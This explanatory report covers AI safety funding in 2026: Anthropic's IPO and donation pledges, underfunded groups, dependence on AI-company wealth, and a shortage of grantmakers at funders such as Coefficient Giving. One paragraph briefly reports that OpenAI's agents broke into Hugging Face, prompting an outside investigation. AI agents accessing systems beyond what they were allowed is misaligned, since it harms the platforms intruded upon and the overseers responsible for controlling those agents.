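The first figure uses the offer price and comes from an Associated Press report carried by KSL. The others are TechCrunch estimates based on a price of about $95 a share, as reported in UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. All four change with the share price, which fell below the offer price within days of the listing. In March, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the founders' pledge at $37.8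 billion.

The seven founders have each promised 80 per cent of their wealth, but Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* points out that the promises are voluntary and the founders can withdraw them. The Navigation Fund, set up by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, announced a much smaller sum of $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund reports that the money seems not to have materialised.

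Anthropic matches employees' gifts of shares at three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for newer staff. About half of its employees take part, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. The company has set aside more than 550 million shares to match pledges that employees made before 30 September. The match gives employees an unusually strong reason to keep their pledges, because if they back out, the charity also loses Anthropic's contribution.

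Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5 per cent of the company's shares to a Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add another 2 per cent each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. The fund is a company wholly owned by Anthropic, not an independent charity. Anthropic's main example of what the fund might pay for is help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts. It also mentions large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, so some policy groups may be unable to benefit.

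Even Anthropic employees who want to donate must wait to sell most of their shares. Employees could sell 10 per cent on the first day and can sell another 35 per cent after the company's first quarterly results. After that, most must schedule sales at least 30 days in advance, and many must wait 60 days. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* sets out the timetable in the prospectus for a slightly smaller offering. The largest release, of up to 3 billion shares, comes after the results for the first quarter of 2027 or 180 days after the prospectus, whichever is earlier, so by the middle of May at the latest. Many employees also cannot give away most of their shares before the spring.

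A donor can also give shares without any charity receiving money to spend. Some employees are expected to use donor-advised funds. A gift to one of these accounts is legally a donation, but the money stays there until the donor recommends a grant to a charity.

Much of the money will go to other causes. Global poverty and animal welfare charities were also preparing for it, and the philosopher Peter Singer called it a "once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to reduce extreme poverty. By McAleese's count, Open Philanthropy had spent about 12 per cent of its money on AI safety. If Anthropic's founders kept their pledges and gave the same share, $13.4 billion of the $112 billion would go to the field. Spending a tenth of that each year would add about $1.3 billion to the annual total. A larger share is quite possible, since Anthropic's founders know the field well, but nobody outside the company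 can say how large.

The expected money could already have affected funding in 2026. In December 2025 Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting new diseases, argued that if large donations were coming, a dollar given before they arrived would do more good than one given afterwards. The timing matters most to a new group that has to pay its staff in January and can't wait for a gift in May.

### Who was still short of money in 2026

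New organisations had access to only a small part of the total. Six of the 13 funders in Manifund's table accept general applications, and they account for $142 million of the 2026 money, or less than 8 per cent. The others mostly look for projects themselves or invite proposals on particular topics. In September, Coefficient launched Project Tailwind, an open call that offers new AI safety organisations from $200,000 to more than $200 million. This has made it easier for founders with no contacts among grantmakers to seek funding.

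The clearest evidence of unfunded projects comes from grantmaking.ai, an initiative hosted by Manifund that distributed $1 million in a round that closed in July 2026. Reviewers endorsed 91 of the 581 applications, but only 33 applications received money. If all 33 were among those endorsed, 58 endorsed projects received nothing from the round. Funding them at the round's average grant of about $30,000 would have cost less than $1.8 million, about a thousandth of what funders expected to give that year. Some of these projects may have found money elsewhere, and reviewers with a tighter budget might have endorsed fewer.

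The supply of small grants to individuals has been uneven in recent years. The Long-Term Future Fund made between 100 and 200 grants a year until 2024, but its public database lists only 20 for 2025. It closed in August 2026, partly because of institutional difficulties with grants to individuals, companies and projects close to policy. BlueDot has since become the main source of very small grants. By November it had made 1,181 "rapid grants" averaging about $3,000, and 95 grants averaging nearly $60,000 to people moving into AI safety or biosecurity. Neither programme is well suited to an independent researcher already in the field who needs a year's salary. The Transformative AI Fund is meant to support such people, but it had not yet published any grants.

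Other groups are short of money because of what they do. Transformer suggested that MIRI, Evitable and PauseAI were unlikely to receive much of Anthropic's wealth. PauseAI campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation in order to serve Anthropic's interests. Coefficient is Transformer's main funder, so Transformer had little reason to give the accusation prominence. But a refusal could have other explanations, such as doubts about the group's methods.

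Tallinn is the obvious alternative for such groups, because his priorities include limits on the speed of AI development and ways to switch AI systems off. But SFF does not want to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI, and in its 2026 round, some applications that its evaluators had recommended did not receive grants through it. ChinaTalk found that independent groups in China had almost no funding, and many foreign funders would find them hard to support. Astralis now funds AI safety work in Asia, including China, but it does not take unsolicited requests.

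Some organisations need a longer commitment more than a larger grant. A senior researcher may refuse a job that depends on next year's grant, so the effects of annual funding can look like a shortage of talent. Established organisations receive longer commitments, such as Redwood's two-year grant and BlueDot's $25.6 million over three years. Organisations that depend on SFF's rounds find it harder to plan. SFF expected its main 2026 round to distribute between $14 million and $28 million but then recommended $63 million, and applicants could not have hired in advance by counting on the extra money. Manifund's table doesn't show how long grants last, so it is unclear how many organisations lack longer commitments.

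### Scrutiny that depends on AI wealth

The field depends heavily on one couple's money. Coefficient accounted for 72 per cent of the 2025 total and more than half of what funders expected to give in 2026, and most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Moskovitz also provided $29 million of SFF's 2026 round and contributed to Lightcone Commons, so an organisation funded by all three may be relying on the same donor for each grant. If the Anthropic money arrives, the field will depend less on the couple and more on the value of AI companies.

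In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI asked two nonprofits, METR and Redwood, to investigate. Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Coefficient had given Redwood about $36.6 million in November 2025, so philanthropy had helped to build one of the few organisations able to do the work. TNW argues that if such groups come to depend on AI shares, a fall in share prices would cut their budgets just as the case for scrutiny became stronger.

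That is true if prices fall because of a serious accident, but if they fall because AI progress has slowed, there may be less need for scrutiny. In either case the organisations would have to lay people off at short notice. This would resemble the FTX collapse, except that, as Kaufman points out, nobody could demand the return of donations employees had made from legitimately earned shares.

Money from AI companies' staff could also affect what reviewers are willing to say. Anthropic's safety policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the policy and is married to one of Anthropic's founders, has written that Anthropic employees "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. Such a nonprofit might meet the requirement because it would own no Anthropic shares, but the donors funding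 its next year of work could lose a great deal if it published a damaging report.

Some funders have tried to stay independent of AI companies. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient says that when it invests in AI companies, it normally gives the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial interest in the policies it funds. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that Coefficient was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, but he and Tuna moved their stake to a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it.

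These rules limit what funders can gain from a favourable review, but they don't oblige anyone to pay for an unfavourable one or to support a campaign that would lower the value of their shares. An organisation has more protection if its funders have unrelated sources of wealth. FAR.AI comes closer to this than most. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* names five main supporters in 2025, including Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and SFF. A fourth, a fund backed by AI companies, has made no new grants in 2026 and appears to be winding down.

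## Grantmakers' accounts of why available money goes unspent

Staff at Coefficient Giving say they don't have time to investigate every promising proposal they receive, let alone start the organisations they think the field is missing. If they are right, some AI safety groups are short of money only because nobody has had time to look at their applications.

### From proposal to payment

In *passive grantmaking*, an organisation sends in a proposal and the funder assesses it. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* sets out the usual steps. An investigator talks to the applicant and writes a short note for senior colleagues, though some teams skip the note for renewals and open calls. If the colleagues are interested, the investigator looks into the applicant's plans, the problems it might face and what it would do with different amounts of money. This typically takes one to three months,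 or four to six for a complex grant, and about 20 hours of the applicant's time. The investigator then makes a written case to a manager and senior leaders, who often decide within two weeks.

After Coefficient approves a grant internally, an outside partner, such as the foundation that Moskovitz and Tuna set up, carries out legal checks and pays it. More than 99.5 per cent of internally approved grants have gone through, so unsuccessful applicants are nearly always turned down earlier, at the stages that take most of the investigator's time. In 2024 the median wait between internal approval and payment ranged from 22 days for American nonprofits to 76 days for universities abroad.

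Small funds use a lighter version. According to ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process*, one person investigates each application and scores it from −5 to +5. Other fund managers can add scores, and the application passes if the average is above about 2.5 to 3.

In *active grantmaking*, a grantmaker identifies a gap in the field, designs an organisation to fill it, looks for a founder and persuades that person to take the money. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient's AI governance and policy team, says in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that active grantmaking takes much more staff time than assessing renewals and applications.

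Many grants fall between the two. In *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (2025), Jake Mendel, who works on Coefficient's technical safety team, describes a researcher who asked him for $10,000 to pay for the computing in one experiment. Mendel encouraged the researcher to plan something larger and eventually gave him and a colleague $1 million. The two founded Theorem, which works on proving software correct, and say they would probably not have been as ambitious without the grant. A grantmaker who only had time to accept or reject the original request would have given at most $10,000.

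### How many grantmakers there are

The usual estimate of the number of AI safety grantmakers comes from Julian Hazell, who spent two and a half years on Muehlhauser's team before leaving for another funder, Astralis. In March 2026 he estimated that 30 to 60 full-time equivalents investigate and recommend AI safety grants. He said he had low confidence in this estimate, which took him 20 minutes. If they direct $1 billion a year in total, each is responsible for an average of about $17 million to $33 million.

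The staff figures in the summer 2026 edition of Manifund's funder bulletin are larger, adding up to 109 full-time equivalents at 11 funders, including 70 at Coefficient and 13 at Longview. With that many staff, $1 billion would be only about $9 million per full-time equivalent.

The two counts probably cover different jobs. Manifund counted staff who work on AI safety, while Hazell counted only those who investigate grants. He thought including programme leaders, advisers and people in related roles would raise his total to between 70 and 90. Coefficient Giving also has a separate team that structures grants, checks recipients and arranges payment, and Manifund may have counted some of them. The bulletin appeared several months later, after Coefficient had started hiring for more than ten posts.

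Marcus Abramovitch, a reader who doubted that there was a shortage of grantmakers, assumed 50 grantmakers and a field of about 1,400 people, or 28 people per grantmaker. If the average organisation has ten staff, each grantmaker would look after about three organisations, many of which would only need a grant renewed. The workload would be even lighter because the 1,400 included staff at AI companies and government institutes, who don't depend on grants.

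A Coefficient grantmaker who posts as cb replied that the number of grantmakers should be compared with the number of people who could be working on AI safety if they had funding. Abramovitch pointed out that this might be almost anybody. Neither ratio shows whether there are too few grantmakers, because one who helps to start organisations can spend months on a single grant, while one who renews existing grants can handle dozens.

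### The evidence that staff time is short

Hazell said he regularly saw proposals that were plausibly good enough for a grant get rejected, or wait longer than they should have, mostly because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. He also said many ideas for new projects never got serious attention. He didn't say how many proposals were affected or how long the delays were.

Coefficient's call for AI governance proposals provides firmer evidence. When Coefficient opened the call, it warned that it might have to pause it if it lacked the staff to assess the proposals. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* says that the call closed on 25 January 2026 because Coefficient wanted to move staff towards finding and filling gaps itself. Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, confirms that his team would have preferred to do both. Coefficient would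 have had little reason to close the call if it had had enough staff.

In the same post, Muehlhauser says that a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. In its spring hiring announcement, Coefficient Giving gives a lower average of "$10M+ per year", but says that many grantmakers direct far more in their first year. The announcement also covers biosecurity, where grants may be smaller. Both figures count all the money a grantmaker directs, including any grants a colleague might otherwise have made. According to Muehlhauser, when Coefficient hires one person fewer, the money usually sits in an account for another year. That delay matters much more if powerful AI is close.

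All these claims come from people recruiting grantmakers or urging others to enter the field. Hazell had just taken another job in grantmaking, and Mendel and Muehlhauser were advertising posts on their own teams. They know the work firsthand, but records of rejections and delays would be stronger evidence than their impressions.

Applicants' waiting times are only partial evidence of how long investigators work on a proposal. In its governance call, Coefficient promised to reply within three weeks to a short expression of interest, and within another three weeks to a full proposal. If both replies took that long, and the investigation, approval and payment took the time Coefficient describes as typical, an American nonprofit could wait five and a half months. Such a wait could exhaust a small group's savings, but it doesn't show whether the investigator was working on the proposal or had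 left it in a queue.

The blogger Scott Alexander was sceptical for a different reason. He has sometimes served as a temporary evaluator for SFF, which recruits people from the community for a month or two and lets them direct millions of dollars. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million, including METR, MATS and the journalism programme Tarbell. He argued that either such grants are easy to judge, in which case Coefficient could make them without more staff, or they are hard and SFF's evaluators must be making a lot of mistakes.

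Muehlhauser answered that a good organisation can have a funding gap for several reasons. It may want less of its money to come from Coefficient, or the extra spending may be useful but less so than Coefficient's other options. Its needs may have grown since its last grant, or its renewal may be waiting for an investigator. Only the last two involve a shortage of staff time. He also expected new staff to spend most of their time on strategy and finding founders, which SFF's evaluators don't do. His answer is reasonable, but it narrows the original claim, because it shows more clearly that Coefficient lacks people to create organisations than that it lacks staff to fund existing ones.

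### The Long-Term Future Fund's overload

The Long-Term Future Fund had a similar problem several years earlier and published figures about it. Asya Bergal wrote about the problem in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) as she stepped down as the fund's chair.

| | 2020 | March 2022 to March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 211 | 878 |
| Grants | 34 | 263 |
| Total value | About $1.3 million | About $9.1 million |

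The fund's managers had other jobs and generally spent three to ten hours a week each on the fund. It received 878 applications a year, or about 17 a week. Six managers working six hours a week each would have had about two hours per application, including time to discuss it and write to the applicant.

Bergal had made the problem worse by replacing three rounds a year with applications at any time, though she still thought the change had brought in good projects that other funders would have missed. Managers could no longer set aside a few busy weeks and had to track many separate deadlines. FTX's collapse then brought more applications and made each decision harder, because the field had less money. As experienced managers left, Bergal had to spend more time assigning work and checking her colleagues' decisions, so applications increasingly waited for her.

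The median reply time was 29 days between January 2022 and April 2023. The mean over the fund's whole history was 54 days, which Bergal attributed to a small number of very long waits. The fund could not reliably reply in time to people who needed a decision by a certain date.

By these figures, the fund accepted about 16 per cent of applicants in 2020 and 30 per cent in 2022–23. The acceptance rate nearly doubled while the managers were overloaded, so the overload led to delays rather than more rejections. The applicants may have improved, or the managers may have become less strict, but either way a funder's acceptance rate is a poor measure of whether it has enough staff.

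Bergal considered hiring more managers, appointing a full-time chair, returning to fixed rounds and letting each manager make grants independently. Hiring had been hard because the people she wanted preferred their own research, and she wasn't convinced they should give it up. A former manager thought the fund should look for people with more time and less expertise. Part-time managers with little support had relied on their personal networks, so applicants they had heard of were much more likely to get money. An overloaded funder may therefore both leave money unspent and give too much to people its staff already know.

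### Why funders don't hire more grantmakers

Hazell says Coefficient has plenty of applicants for grantmaking jobs but few who meet its standard. Muehlhauser said it routinely hires fewer people than it planned, and in May 2026 it extended a deadline because too few had applied. Mendel was the only candidate left when Coefficient offered him his job. He explains that the technical team wants people who could succeed as researchers, most of whom don't want to stop doing research. Grantmakers' work is also mostly invisible, and they rarely have six months to study one question.

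Hazell said that Coefficient also found it much harder to hire people who could manage others and set strategy than to hire bright young generalists. Alexander took this to mean that a grantmaker needed about six years' experience. Muehlhauser disagreed, and named four people his team had hired straight from university or around the time of graduate school. But he said that Coefficient could take on only so many juniors before it needed more managers. Limited mentorship capacity therefore restricts funders as well as the research groups they fund. A manager also cannot check a junior grantmaker's judgement of a founder as quickly as a junior researcher's paper.

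Coefficient may also be searching too narrowly. Another reader noted that all four of the young recruits had attended Harvard or Oxford.

The staff that funders do hire may have the wrong background. One reader of Mendel's post had criticised Coefficient and then spoken to its staff three times. After those conversations, the reader thought that Coefficient could fund work on the hardest parts of alignment, but that most of its grantmakers lacked the technical understanding to recognise good proposals. Mendel partly agrees. He writes that Coefficient often neglects an area because nobody on the team can tell good proposals from bad. A colleague of his said that without him, the team would have made fewer and worse grants in interpretability and theory.

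The same objection applies to policy. People who have come straight from university can't have spent long in government, so they may struggle to judge whether a proposal could get through a legislature. Both of the largest funders have been trying to recruit for this area. Coefficient hired Caleb Watney in 2026 to lead its AI policy work in Washington, and Longview Philanthropy's *US AI Policy Grantmaker* advertises for about three people. If expertise is the constraint, hiring ten more generalists would speed up the assessment of familiar projects but do little for neglected ones.

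### Ways to give money with less labour

Some critics think hiring can't solve the problem, because if a person has to assess each grant, grantmaking can only grow as fast as its staff. Hazell estimated that Coefficient's programme staff for catastrophic risks roughly doubled between 2019 and 2022, and grew by a factor of 2 to 2.5 over the following three years. A team that doubles every three years grows by about 26 per cent a year. If the available money triples in a year, each grantmaker on such a team has to direct about 2.4 times as much as before.

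In *regranting*, a funder gives several experts a budget each and lets them choose the recipients, usually while they keep their own jobs. Manifund works partly in this way. The critic who spoke to Coefficient sent it a list of about ten possible grantmakers, many of whom didn't want to leave research but would have been interested in regranting. Regranting could bring in the technical expertise that Coefficient lacks. But regrantors are part-time too, and the Long-Term Future Fund shows how easily a main job takes time away from part-time grantmaking. Regrantors would probably also find many of their recipients among people they know, so applicants without contacts might do no better.

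Prizes let funders avoid choosing recipients in advance. The Ansari X Prize offered $10 million for the first private crewed spacecraft to reach space twice within two weeks, and 26 teams spent more than $100 million trying to win it. An *advance market commitment* is a promise to buy a product that meets a set standard. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation made a $1.5 billion commitment of this kind for pneumococcal vaccines, and manufacturers have since supplied enough to immunise more than 200 million children.

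Judges could recognise success in these examples, which they can't do in much of AI safety. They can verify that a spacecraft has reached space, but there is no agreed test for whether an alignment method will work on a much more capable model. Prizes would suit narrower tasks, such as reproducing an important result or building secure computing tools to a fixed specification. They also pay after the work is done, so they are little help to a researcher who needs a salary in the meantime. Somebody still has to design the contest and judge the entries, though this work doesn't grow in proportion to the money.

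Larger and longer grants are the simplest option. A two-year grant requires half as many renewals as two one-year grants, and an organisation with unrestricted money can add a project without going back to its funder. Unrestricted grants save work later but are harder to assess at first, because the funder must judge a whole organisation rather than one project. Coefficient set a higher standard for general support in its governance call for that reason. Larger and longer grants work best for organisations with a track record, and would direct still more of the money to groups that funders already know.

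A reader called Buhl asked why Coefficient didn't lower its standard of rigour instead of hiring. Hazell replied that, as far as he could tell, AI safety funders had already lowered theirs over the previous year.

### Too few grantmakers or too few good projects

Abramovitch concluded instead that if funders have more money than they can place, some grantmakers should perhaps leave to run the projects the field lacks. Muehlhauser's account gives this view some support. He wrote in late 2025 that most of the activities that would help had no significant project behind them, mainly because funders didn't receive promising applications for them. The gaps he listed included better ways to report AI incidents and technology for verifying international AI treaties.

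Hazell's answer to the shortage is that grantmakers can help create projects by spending time searching for founders. Much of his team's success had come from finding people outside its networks who had since built large organisations. If founders are as scarce as incubators describe, though, several funders could end up pursuing the same few people. Hazell thought that founding an ambitious organisation was probably even more neglected than grantmaking, and that the choice would be close for someone able to do either.

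The explanations predict different results if funders doubled their grantmaking staff.

| What is scarce | Expected effect of doubling the staff |
|---|---|
| Grantmakers' time | Giving roughly doubles, waits get shorter and the new grants are about as good as the old ones |
| Mechanisms that need little labour | Giving roughly doubles, but falls behind again if the money keeps growing faster than the staff |
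| Grantmakers with the right expertise | Familiar areas get more money, and neglected ones change only if the recruits know them well |
| Projects worth funding | Giving rises only slightly, or rises while the new grants get worse |

### What happened as Coefficient and Longview grew

The growth of Coefficient's technical safety team is the closest thing to this test. Mendel reports that the team tripled in size in about a year, reaching three grant investigators in late 2025. Its annual grants rose from $40 million to over $140 million, and the team thought the impact per dollar had stayed about the same. We would expect this result if grantmakers' time were scarce, and it is hard to reconcile with a severe shortage of good projects.

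However, the team was judging its own grants, and many were too recent to have produced much. Causation could also run partly the other way, because an organisation that plans to give more in an area will hire more people to work on it. The team's investigators may have arrived at the same time as a larger budget and better applicants.

In 2026, giving grew faster than the number of people plausibly could have. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that its commitments to technical safety, security and field-building rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and were on track to exceed $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient committed $352 million in August alone. It had shortened its investigations and usually required only one person besides the investigator to approve a grant. It approved $10 million for a new mathematics institute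 12 days after the first conversation, but the founder had won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and most applicants can't expect such speed.

Coefficient had also made much larger grants. Its grants to Resolution and Redwood, together with $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, total nearly $300 million. That is almost as much as it committed to this work in all of 2025.

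Coefficient could triple its giving mainly by simplifying approvals and writing larger cheques, so it could have fixed some of the earlier shortage without hiring anyone. It still says that staff time is its main constraint. This may be true of active grantmaking, since larger cheques don't make founders easier to find. Coefficient also expects to keep rejecting good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets, so more staff would not lead it to fund every good proposal.

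Longview's growth shows a similar pattern, though the figures are rougher. It directed about $60 million in 2025 and ended the year with six AI grantmakers. By summer 2026, Manifund counted 13 staff working on AI safety, some of whom may not have been grantmakers. The total on Longview's website rose by $177 million in the first half of 2026, about six times the previous year's rate. Its grantmaking staff had at most roughly doubled, so each person was directing far more money. Longview mainly advises other donors, so much of the increase may have come from new clients who were ready to give.

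More grantmakers could attract money as well as distribute it, because donors are more willing to give when they trust someone to find and check the projects. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* says that the money it directed for donors other than Good Ventures (Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation) more than doubled that year, to over $200 million across all causes. That fits the argument, but the increase could also have come from more rich people becoming interested in the causes Coefficient supports.

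Neither funder's totals show whether the larger grants are as useful as the smaller ones were. That will depend largely on how well the recipients grow. Kairos, which has $50 million from Coefficient for two years, had doubled in size in six months and planned to double again in the next six, with ten hiring rounds open at once. It intends to use some of the money to incubate new organisations, which will need founders, managers and, before long, their own grants.
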